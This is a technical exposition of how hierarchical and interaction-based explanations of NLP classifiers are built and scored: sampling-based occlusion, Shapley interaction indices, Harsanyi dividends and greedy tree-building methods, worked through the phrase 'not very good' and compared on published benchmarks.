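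Direct feed can mislead because a model trained on sentences may behave oddly on fragments. To show an extreme case, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews plus isolated words with their labels reversed. It classified whole sentences as accurately as before, so its test accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But the correlation between direct feed's word scores and a linear model's coefficients fell from 0.68 to −0.38, and its correlation with people's phrase scores fell from 0.56 to 0.09. The two methods they propose instead stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, so the result shows that direct feed can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does.

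### Sampling and Occlusion

The first of those methods, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), keeps the phrase inside a sentence but changes the words near it. Jin and colleagues define a phrase's *N-context independent importance* as the average effect of masking it, over all the contexts that could fill the $N$ words around it:

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta}\setminus p;\hat{x}_\delta)\big]$$

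Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the neighbouring words, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements for them. SOC estimates the average like this:

1. Blank out the words within $N$ positions of the phrase.
2. Have a language model fill the blanks, given the phrase and any words farther away.
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
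4. Record the difference, repeat for $K$ samples, and average.

Suppose the phrase is "very" in "The film is very interesting" and $N$ is 1. The language model might replace "is" and "interesting" to give "The film was very slow", and SOC would then measure the effect of masking "very" in that sentence.

The language model is a pair of LSTMs, one for each reading direction, trained on the classifier's training text. It is used to generate contexts because most longer phrases occur too rarely in that text to draw enough contexts directly from real sentences.

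In the running example, there are three contexts for "good" that keep the words in order and place "very" next to it or leave it out along with "not":

| Context | Score with "good" | Score without "good" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not very | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| very | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| none | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The average is 0.67, so "good" is now positive, but its exact score depends on how often the language model samples each context. If one sample out of twenty contained "not very", nine contained only "very" and ten contained neither, "good" would score 2.2. "Very good" would then follow "not" in one sample out of ten and score 2.4, so the tree would show "very" strengthening "good". Under equal weights, "very good" would follow "not" half the time and score 0, below the 0.67 for "good".

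So a phrase's SOC score is not strictly independent of context. The replacement words depend on the phrase, so the score reflects the contexts in which the phrase usually appears. The score also depends on the words outside the window, which stay unchanged. A large enough window removes this second dependence, but the first remains.

SOC is also slower than CD. With 20 samples, each phrase needs 40 runs of the classifier, not counting the sampling itself. Scoring all 210 unbroken phrases in a 20-word sentence takes about 8,400 runs, compared with about 210 for CD.

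The documentation for the released code, INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), includes sample scores for a review containing "the best film". "Best" scores 0.829, "film" 0.095 and "best film" 0.806, which is slightly less than the sum of the two words' scores. Adding "the" raises the phrase's score to 1.005. The interactions are small, as one would hope for such a plain phrase. Each score uses 20 random contexts, so some of the difference may be noise.

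### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

The second method applies the same idea inside the network. Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) still carries $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from layer to layer, but it changes CD's rule for activation functions. Where CD uses the context part from the actual sentence, SCD averages over contexts:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h-\beta)]$$

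The language model first supplies replacement contexts, as in SOC. The classifier runs on each new sentence, and SCD stores the input $h$ to every activation function $\sigma$. To score the phrase, SCD subtracts $\beta$ from each stored value and averages the resulting changes in $\sigma$'s output.

For the same tanh unit with $\beta = 1$, suppose three sampled sentences give $h$ values of 1, 3 and −1. Removing the phrase's part lowers the output by 0.76, 0.03 and 0.20, so the phrase's score is the average, 0.33, which no longer depends on the context in the original sentence.

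INK Lab's LSTM code departs from this definition by including the original sentence in the average as one more context. With 20 samples, that sentence supplies one of 21 terms, so the score still depends on it slightly. Like CD, SCD needs new rules for each architecture, whereas SOC needs only the ability to run the classifier.

### How the scores compare

Jin and colleagues tested these methods on LSTM and BERT classifiers for the SST-2, Yelp reviews, and TACRED datasets, using windows of $N = 10$ words and $K = 20$ samples. The TACRED task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and an employer.

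The table gives the SST-2 results. The word columns show the correlation between each method's word scores and the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order. The phrase columns show the correlation between each method's phrase scores and human phrase scores, which the classifiers had not seen in training. GradSHAP is a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, and "corpus contexts" means the contexts come from training sentences instead of a language model.

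| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Direct feed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Corpus contexts | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

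On BERT, SOC clearly leads, and varying the context raises occlusion's phrase correlation from 0.41 to 0.66. The sampling helps very little on the LSTM, where SOC's phrase correlation is 0.565 and direct feed's is 0.559.

Jin and colleagues suggest that sentiment models handle fragments better than relation models do. The results on TACRED support this, since direct feed's word correlation on BERT is only 0.20, compared with 0.80 for SOC. But direct feed also does poorly on BERT's sentiment classifier, so the difference between tasks can't be the whole explanation. BERT seems to handle fragments worse than the LSTM does, whatever the task.

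GradSHAP gives each word one score and adds the scores up, so it cannot represent negation. Its phrase correlation on BERT is nevertheless 0.599, almost the same as SCD's 0.602 and far above CD's. A method can apparently match most of SST-2's phrase scores without showing any interactions between words, so this is a weak test of hierarchical explanations, which are meant to show those interactions.

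The word columns have a different bias. A linear model fits one coefficient per word across all the contexts in which the word occurs, so its coefficients resemble scores averaged over contexts. Jin and colleagues checked this by averaging every method's scores over all 2,210 SST-2 test sentences. On the LSTM, CD's word correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and SOC's only from 0.72 to 0.74, so averaging accounts for about half of the gap between them. On BERT it accounts for much less, since occlusion rose from 0.22 to 0.29, far below SOC's 0.63.

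On SST-2, Jin and colleagues found that replacing the neighbours with sampled words worked better than replacing them with padding, and that more samples generally helped. Widening the window helped at first, then stopped making a difference. They conclude that words seldom interact with distant ones, but say the quality of the language model may also limit the benefit of wider windows.

### What people's phrase scores can show

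Even a perfect correlation with people's scores would show only that an explanation is plausible to people, not that it is faithful to the model. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question almost no weight, and a human judge would mark that explanation as wrong.

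Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with people isn't meaningless. Occlusion and gradient methods don't use the human labels, so any agreement has to come through the model. SOC's 0.66 is therefore decent evidence that it picks up something real about BERT. But the score can't be used to rank the methods by faithfulness, because a method that hid BERT's peculiarities would score higher than one that revealed them. Averaging over many contexts could well hide peculiarities, especially those that occur only next to certain words.

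### What replaces the missing phrase

SOC replaces the words around a phrase with plausible ones but still replaces the phrase itself with padding. If the phrase is long, the result is a sentence with a long run of padding, unlike anything in the training data.

Other methods replace the removed word and leave its context unchanged. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) averages the model's output over possible replacements, weighted by how likely they are. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) likewise uses a language model to sample replacements. This makes the input more natural, but the score then measures how the word differs from its likely alternatives, not what it contributes compared with nothing. If the most likely substitute for "good" is "great",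 swapping them hardly affects the output, and "good" gets a score near zero.

Jin and colleagues point out that SOC could sample both the context and the replacement, but they found no evidence that this improved its results. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) observes that a language model used for sampling can produce grammatical text that makes no sense for the task, and that its errors probably accumulate when it replaces several words at once. This could affect SOC, which replaces many words at once when its window is ten words.

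*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the same concern about deleting whole tokens from the input of larger generative models such as Llama. In its comparison on six large models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of method: plain occlusion, and ReAgent, which swaps in plausible alternatives.

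### General habits and single decisions

A deeper objection to averaging over contexts is that it measures how the model generally treats a phrase, when the reader wants to know why the model made a particular decision. In "not very good", removing "good" raises the score by 3, yet SOC gives "good" a score of +0.67, or +2.2 with the more realistic weights.

Jin and colleagues answer that general scores explain a single prediction once they are arranged in a tree. As a phrase grows, fewer neighbouring words are left to replace. At the root there are none, so the score is the model's output for the actual sentence minus its output for padding. A reader would see that the model usually treats "very good" as positive, that this sentence scores −3, and that the score changes where "not" joins the phrase.

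This answer is good when the interacting words are close together, but less convincing when they are far apart. If "not" is at one end of a clause and "good" is at the other, a tree that joins only neighbouring spans brings them together at a node that also contains everything in between, so the reader can't tell from that node's score which words were responsible.

We can make SOC more specific by holding chosen words fixed and varying only the rest. In the running example, with "not" fixed, the differences for "good" are −3 with "very" present and −2 without it, for an average of −2.5. But we have to suspect that "not" matters before we know to fix it.

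Sometimes, however, the general habit is exactly what matters. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied BERT classifiers that labelled harmless text as hate speech because it named a group, such as Muslims. They used SOC to find the words that the model treated as hateful on average, and many were group names. They then retrained the model with a penalty on those words' scores:

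$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary training loss, $S$ is the list of group names, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares this penalty with a penalty on plain occlusion scores and with deleting the names. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the model flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The news articles all mention groups, and Kennedy and colleagues assumed that none of the articles were hateful.

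| Training method | F1, posts from Gab | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The occlusion penalty discourages the model from using a group name even where the surrounding words make it hateful. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the SOC penalty still lets the model use such combinations, because it targets only the name's general effect. The results from Gab, a social network, are consistent with this, but F1 varied by about three points between runs, and the two penalties performed about equally well on a second dataset. Pushing SOC scores towards zero also changed the model's behaviour on new text in the expected direction, which is better evidence for SOC because it doesn't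 depend on whether anyone finds the scores convincing.

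## Measuring how much words interact

In the first tree for "not very good", the interaction at the root was −6. That number combines several effects. "Not" could be acting on "good", on "very", or on the two together, and one subtraction can't separate these effects.

### What a group adds beyond its subgroups

The Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1963, separates them. It is what remains of a group's score after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

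$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

| Group | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
| very good | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| not good | −2 − 2 | −4 |
| not very | 0 | 0 |
| not very good | −3 − (2 + 1 − 4 + 0) | −2 |

"Not" and "very" have dividends of 0 on their own, so the total is −3, the model's output. The dividends of the single words and pairs add up to only −1. The remaining −2 is due to "not" also reversing the effect of "very", which turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The −6 at the root is the sum of −4, 0 and −2, the three dividends that join "not" to other words.

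For any subset of the words, the dividends of the groups inside it add up to the subset's score. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that no other measure has this property. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this exact match as a theoretical guarantee that interactions explain a model faithfully. That seems too strong, because any table of scores, even random ones, can be rewritten as dividends, so the match is not evidence of how the model works.

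They also found that the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's scores on every masked version of a question. This finding is more informative, because so few interactions would not reproduce a table of random scores. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same concentration in models ranging from BERT-large to Qwen2.5-14B.

Part of this sparsity comes from a second kind of interaction. Suppose either "great" or "superb" raises a score to 1, and having both adds nothing. The dividends are 1, 1 and −1, but a single "or" interaction of 1 describes the same behaviour. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains the procedure, which Qin and colleagues also follow. It splits each score into an "and" part and an "or" part, using a learned split that leaves the fewest strong interactions. This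 shortens the list of interactions, but the list is no longer the only possible one.

### Averaging over contexts

A dividend measures an interaction with all other words absent. The Shapley interaction index averages over which other words are present. For words $i$ and $j$ in a text of $n$ words it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

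where $N$ is the set of all the words. In the running example each pair has only two possible contexts, the third word absent or present, and each gets a weight of one half.

| Pair | Third word absent (dividend) | Average (Shapley index) | Third word present |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| not very | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| not good | −4 | −5 | −6 |

"Very" and "good" interact positively in the first column, not at all in the second and negatively in the third. All three answers are correct, because "very" adds 1 to "good" in isolation, subtracts 1 after "not" and adds 0 on average. Fumagalli and colleagues call the three columns pure, partial and full effects, and show that they differ only in how they treat larger groups. The first column leaves out the −2 that belongs to all three words, the second includes half of it and the third includes all of it.

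Researchers disagree about which column to use. Jin and colleagues require context independence, which leads to the first. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) use the average in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* because they hold that an interaction between two phrases depends closely on its context. But the average has the same weakness as a single word's Shapley value. A 0 for "very good" could mean that the two words never interact or that they interact in opposite ways in different contexts. The first and third columns at least describe inputs a reader can look at.

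Comparing the columns can also be useful, because a word whose effect changes sign between them must be interacting with other words. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Taken alone, "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value and its effect in the full sentence were both positive. Its average interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strongly positive.

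The columns also differ in how many model scores they need. The first and third need four per pair, or $2^s$ for a group of $s$ words. The average, like an exact Shapley value, needs scores for all $2^n$ subsets. Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging over only a few neighbouring spans, two in their experiments, and masking everything else. If every word in "not a very good film" is its own span, the neighbours of "very" and "good" are "a" and "film". "Not" stays masked throughout, so the measure misses the reversal that the averaging was meant to capture.

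### Treating a group as one player

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, start from Shapley values instead. They glue a group of words $S$ together so that its members always enter the game at the same time, and compute the Shapley value of this combined player $[S]$. From it they subtract the value each member would have if the other members were missing:

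$$B([S]) = \phi([S]) - \sum_{a \in S} \phi(a)$$

For "not good", the combined player changes the score by −2 if it enters before "very" and by −3 if it enters after, for an average of −2.5. "Not" is worth 0 in a game without "good", and "good" is worth 2 or 3 in a game without "not", for an average of 2.5. So $B$ is −2.5 − 0 − 2.5 = −5, which equals the Shapley interaction index, as it always does for a pair.

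$B$ and the dividend differ for larger groups because $B$ adds up every interaction inside the group, while the dividend counts only the interaction that requires all its members. For the whole phrase, $B$ is −3 − (0 + 0 + 2) = −5, and the dividend is −2.

Zhang and colleagues then divide $B$ between the two halves of a group, which they need for building trees:

$$B([S]) = B([S_1]) + B([S_2]) + B_{\text{between}}(S_1, S_2)$$

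With "not" as $S_1$ and "very good" as $S_2$, both internal terms are 0, so the whole −5 comes from interaction between the parts. Of this, −6 comes from groups that contain words from both parts, which is the interaction at the root of the original tree. The remaining +1 is a correction for "very good", whose internal interaction is 1 in a game without "not" and averages 0 in a game that includes it.

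A group of $m$ words contains $2^m - m - 1$ possible interactions. Positive and negative interactions cancel when added, so $B$ can be near zero even when the words interact strongly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, therefore look for the divisions of a group into coalitions that give the highest and lowest totals, and report the difference. In the running example, the highest total is 3, from "not" and "very good" as separate coalitions, and the lowest is −3, from all three words as one coalition. This shortcut gives 6, which is close to the 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 from adding the sizes of the interactions and ignoring their signs.

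### How one part changes the other's attribution

Another way to detect an interaction is to remove one group of words and see whether the other group's attribution changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, measure this in both directions:

$$\phi_{ij} = \big|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\big| + \big|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\big|$$

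Here $A(c_i)$ is the score that some attribution method gives to the group $c_i$, and $A^{-c_j}(c_i)$ is its score once $c_j$ has been removed. (The printed formula has $c_i$ in place of $c_j$ in the second term, evidently by mistake.)

If $A$ is simple masking, "very" scores −1 in the full phrase and 0 when "good" is removed. "Good" scores −3 in the full phrase and −2 when "very" is removed. Each score changes by 1, so the interaction is 2. The same calculation gives 4 for "not very" and 12 for "not good", twice the sizes in the last column of the earlier table.

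Ju and colleagues prove that with masking as the attribution method, both differences reduce to the four-term expression in the square brackets of the Shapley index, with every other word present. The usual pairwise difference is therefore a special case of their measure. They attribute that difference to Chen and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues average it over several contexts, and the proof covers only the full context. Ju and colleagues' experiments stay close to the special case because more elaborate attribution methods would multiply the computation. With masking, a text of $n$ words takes about $3n^2$ runs of the model, or 1,200 for 20 words, and storing earlier results avoids about half of these runs.

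Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, extend the idea to all contexts. They treat the attribution of one word as the payoff of a new game, in which the other words are the players, and compute each player's Shapley value. The result, a meta-attribution, measures how much word $j$ influences the attribution of word $i$. For "good", with Shapley values as the underlying attribution, the game has four outcomes:

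| Other words present | Shapley value of "good" |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| very | 2.5 |
| not | 0 |
| not, very | −0.17 |

"Not" changes the value by −2 if it is added first and by −2.67 if it is added after "very", so its meta-attribution is the average, −2.33. The meta-attribution of "very" is 0.17. Added to the value of 2 that "good" has alone, these give −0.17, the puzzling Shapley value from the first example.

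Meta-attributions can be directed, so that $j$ affects $i$ more than $i$ affects $j$, when they are built on gradient-based attributions but not when they are built on Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. Multiplying each input by its gradient makes the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ twice as large as the reverse, whereas Shapley values make the two influences equal. The direction therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the model, and it doesn't show that one word causes another to matter.

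The method was applied to Gemma 3, a generative model, using attributions that trace the output back through the network's layers. In a prompt about classifying a radiology report, "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism", possibly because "embolism" already implies the lungs. However, the test covered only a few prompts and didn't check faithfulness.

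Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, defines a directed interaction without using an attribution. It measures how much more information one group of words provides about the output when another group is present, then subtracts the second group's average interaction with everything else. Lu wants a direction because a symmetric index gives both words equal credit even when one dominates.

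### Cooperation, conflict and redundancy

Zhang and colleagues read a positive interaction as cooperation and a negative one as conflict. On this reading, "not" and "good" conflict, since their interaction is −5. But the sign depends on which output the score measures, and Zhang and colleagues use the score of the predicted class. If the model predicts "negative" and the score is the negative class's minus the positive class's, every number in the running example changes sign. The interaction becomes +5, so "not" and "good" cooperate to produce the negative prediction.

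A negative interaction can also mean that two words are redundant. In the earlier example with "great" and "superb", either word alone raised the score to 1 and both together also gave 1, so their interaction was 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, even though both words raise the score. A model that outputs probabilities will produce many interactions of this kind, because more praise can barely raise the score of a review that is already 98% likely to be positive.

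Ju and colleagues take absolute values because an algorithm that looks for the largest signed interaction would join "very" and "good", at 0, before "not" and "good", at −5, even though the latter interaction is the strongest in the phrase. But absolute values don't distinguish a reversal from a reinforcement, so a reader also needs the phrase scores.

### Choosing an index

A long sentence has far too many dividends to list, so most users stop at pairs and must decide how to handle interactions among three or more words. The Shapley interaction index divides these interactions among the pairs, but the word and pair values together don't add up to the model's output. In the running example, the Shapley values of the words add up to −3 and the pair values to −6, for a total of −9. *TT-FSI* (2026) and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compare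 several indices that do add up to the model's output.

- The $k$-Shapley index keeps the same values for pairs and corrects those for single words.
- The Shapley–Taylor index leaves each single word with its own dividend and pushes everything larger onto the pairs.
- The faithful Shapley index chooses the values that best reproduce the model's scores on subsets of the input.

| Index | not | very | good | not very | very good | not good |
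|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −4.67 |
| $k$-Shapley and faithful Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | −1 | 0 | −5 |

With three words, the $k$-Shapley and faithful indices always coincide. Each row adds up to −3, but neither can reproduce the whole table of scores, because both omit the three-word term. The Shapley–Taylor values are exact for single words and wrong by 0.67 for every pair. The faithful values are wrong by 0.33 everywhere except for the full phrase, which makes their total squared error half as large. They also give "not" a score of 0.33, although "not" alone has no effect in this model. The faithful index is therefore better for predicting the model's behaviour on shortened inputs, while Shapley–Taylor is better for reading each single-word score as the effect of that word alone. Doubling the meta-attributions in the previous example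 gives the Shapley–Taylor pair values, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general.

### Sampling error and noise

For longer sentences, researchers have to sample contexts. Zhang and colleagues estimated all the Shapley values in a sentence twice, from separate samples, and compared the results. The values became stable at about 1,000 samples. On sentences of up to ten words, where they could calculate $B$ exactly, the estimates were also accurate with that many samples or more. BERT was the least stable of the models they tested, which they attributed to its more complex interactions. A BERT explanation from a few hundred samples may therefore contain interactions that would not appear in a second run.

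The accuracy of an estimate of $B$ depends on the sampling method as well as the number of samples. One way to estimate $B$ for "very good" is to estimate the Shapley values of "very good", "very" and "good" separately and subtract. The samples for "very good" swing between +3 and −3 and those for "good" between +2 and −2, so with 1,000 samples each, the result has a standard error of about 0.11. Computing the whole four-term difference in each sampled context reduces the swing to between +1 and −1, and the standard error to about 0.03.

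Errors in the model scores also affect large groups more. The dividend of a group of $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ model scores. If each score contains an independent error of the same size, the typical error in the dividend is $2^{k/2}$ times as large, which is 2 times for a pair and 32 times for ten words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* states that small noise in the output can significantly affect the extracted interactions, especially those among many words, and describes a way to learn and remove a small noise term.

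Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured the interactions between words in 50 open language models. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Where the new wording altered a model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign. Most were unstable even where the answer stayed the same, and interactions among many words were the least stable. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal patterns are unreliable. Some of the instability is surely real, but interactions among many words would be the least stable even if the new wording only added a little noise to every score.

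### What stands in for a missing word

All these measures depend on $v$, and therefore on what replaces an absent word. Zhang and colleagues use a padding vector, and Chen and colleagues use a padding token. Other researchers use a vector of zeros or words sampled from real text.

Natural replacements can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model adds 1 for "highly" and 1 for "recommended", with no interaction, and a language model fills each gap with the most likely word. Given either word, the language model restores the other. Each word alone then scores 2, and so does the pair, which gives an interaction of −2. Fumagalli and colleagues derive this effect for linear models in general. Replacements that depend on the remaining words mix correlations in the data into the interactions, while a fixed baseline correctly gives zero.

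Lu found a similar distortion in single-word values. A BERT classifier judged "plot is fun but confusing" to be negative, and the ranking that held up best in tests placed "plot" as the second most important word for that verdict. But when one sampled replacement changed the review to "practice is fun but brief", the classifier gave it a 51% probability of being negative, compared with 3% for "plot is fun but brief". In that context, restoring "plot" seems to make the review more positive. Lu's remedy is to prefer replacements that leave the classifier undecided.

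The most direct evidence comes from Jumelet and Zuidema's *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023). They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets of two types until the networks made no mistakes. A network that does this perfectly must relate each bracket to its partner, so a good measure should rank that interaction above all others. They also tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on CoLA and checked how highly each measure ranked a word's interaction with its grammatical parent. In the table, 1 means the expected interaction always came first, and 0.5 is chance.

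| Replacement | Brackets, Shapley index | Brackets, Shapley–Taylor | CoLA, Shapley index | CoLA, Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Padding token | – | – | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Symbols sampled one by one | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Symbols sampled together | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sampled to fit what remains | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | – |
| The other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

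On brackets, the choice of replacement matters far more than the choice of index. Zero vectors do little better than chance, while swapping each bracket for one of the other type works perfectly. On CoLA, the zero vector works best. The CoLA figures are weaker evidence because nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on grammatical parents, but they don't support assuming that a mask that works on one model will work on another.

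The choice of mask can even change the sign of the measured interaction. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured synergy, the information that two source texts provide jointly about a third text beyond what they provide separately. Deleting a source gave an average synergy of +0.32 bits per token. Keeping it but blocking the model's attention to it gave −0.09, and the sign reversed in 59% of the samples. That measure differs from the Shapley-based ones, but it also subtracts separate effects from a joint one, so a small distortion in the scores can be larger than the difference. It is worth repeating the calculation with a second mask before calling two words cooperative or conflicting.

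## Building the tree

Interaction scores measure how strongly words affect one another, but building a tree also requires deciding which words to join first. Twenty words can form about 1.8 billion binary trees if only neighbours may join (the adjacency rule), and about 8 × 10²¹ without that rule. Researchers use greedy procedures rather than checking every tree. These procedures make the join or cut that looks best at each step and never revise it.

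### Four greedy procedures

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from Singh and colleagues, works from the bottom up and grows phrases outwards from the highest-scoring words:

1. Score every word with CD and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take out the top group, along with any others that score nearly as high, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word. Put the longer groups in the queue, ranked by how much the extra word raises the score.
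4. Repeat until every word has been selected.

Any other way of scoring phrases can replace CD here.

HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), from Chen and colleagues, works from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as a single span.
2. For every possible cut in every current span, measure the interaction between the two pieces that the cut would create.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
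4. Score the two new spans, and repeat until only single words remain.

HEDGE scores a span by running the model on that span alone and subtracting the highest output among the other classes from the predicted class's output.

The interaction trees of Zhang and colleagues go from the bottom up again. At each step they merge the two neighbours with the largest interaction density:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}| + |B_{a'a}| + |B_{bb'}| + |\phi_a| + |\phi_b|}$$

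Here $B_{ab}$ is the interaction between groups $a$ and $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are their outer neighbours, and $\phi$ is a group's Shapley value. Because the density is a share, a weak interaction between two words that have little other effect can have a higher density than a stronger interaction between words with large effects of their own.

*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops the adjacency rule. Its method, HE, also works from the bottom up, but at each step it merges the two groups that most change each other's attribution when removed, wherever they are in the text.

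### One phrase, three different first joins

The next table shows these procedures applied to "not very good". ACD uses the positive-sentiment scores of phrases on their own, HEDGE explains the predicted class, "negative", and HE uses masking as its attribution method.

| Method | Values compared | Words joined first |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | "good" starts at 2; adding "very" raises it by 1 | very, good |
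| HEDGE | cut after "not": 6; cut after "very": 5 | not, very |
| Interaction tree | density of "not very": 0.26; of "very good": 0 | not, very |
| HE | not and good: 12; not and very: 4; very and good: 2 | not, good |

The interaction between "not" and "very" has size 1 and their Shapley values have sizes 2.67 and 0.17, so the density of "not very" is $r$ = 1/3.83. "Very" and "good" have an average interaction of 0, so their density is also 0.

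All four procedures analyse the same model, so the first join depends on the rule the analyst chose. ACD's tree first shows "very" strengthening "good", then "not" reversing the result. HE's tree shows the reversal at its first join. In the other two trees, neither effect appears until the root. These two trees have the same shape but different numbers because they score "not very" differently. HEDGE scores the pair on its own, which gives 0, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a single player and use its Shapley value, which is −2.5.

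HEDGE's choice to cut after "very" is also questionable by its own standard of cutting where the interaction is weakest. That cut splits groups with dividends of −4, +1 and −2, which sum to −5. A cut after "not" would split groups with dividends of −4, 0 and −2, which sum to −6. The first total is smaller in magnitude only because the +1 cancels part of the negative dividends. Ignoring signs, HEDGE's cut breaks up 7 units of interaction, while the cut after "not" would break up 6.

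Different methods also produce conflicting trees for real models. Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with ACD on a negative film review that an LSTM had classified as positive. In HEDGE's tree, "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive, which would explain the error. ACD's tree gave "bravura" and "emptiness" the opposite signs and didn't show that interaction. Chen and colleagues call HEDGE's tree correct because it matches what the words mean. That match makes the tree plausible, but it doesn't show that the tree is faithful to how the LSTM made its decision.

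The choice of phrase scorer also affects how stable the tree is. Singh and colleagues ran their clustering on images of handwritten digits, before and after small changes designed to fool the network, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree. The correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 with CD and 0.13 to 0.26 with occlusion. An unstable tree is hard to trust, although stability alone doesn't show that a tree is faithful to the network.

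### Trees that change with the class

HEDGE cuts where the signed interaction is lowest, not where it is smallest in size. If the score measures "positive" instead of "negative", the two possible cuts in the running example score −6 and −5, so HEDGE cuts after "not" and the tree joins "very good". With two classes, "why negative?" and "why not positive?" are the same question, yet HEDGE builds a different tree for each. This dependence on sign is probably also why HEDGE recovered none of the true groups in one of the two families of logical functions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

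ACD has the same weakness. With scores for "negative", "good" starts at −2, while "not" and "very" start at 0. ACD selects those two words first, joins them, and then adds "good", which raises the score by 3, so "very good" never appears in the tree. HE and the interaction density use absolute values, so reversing the sign doesn't change their trees.

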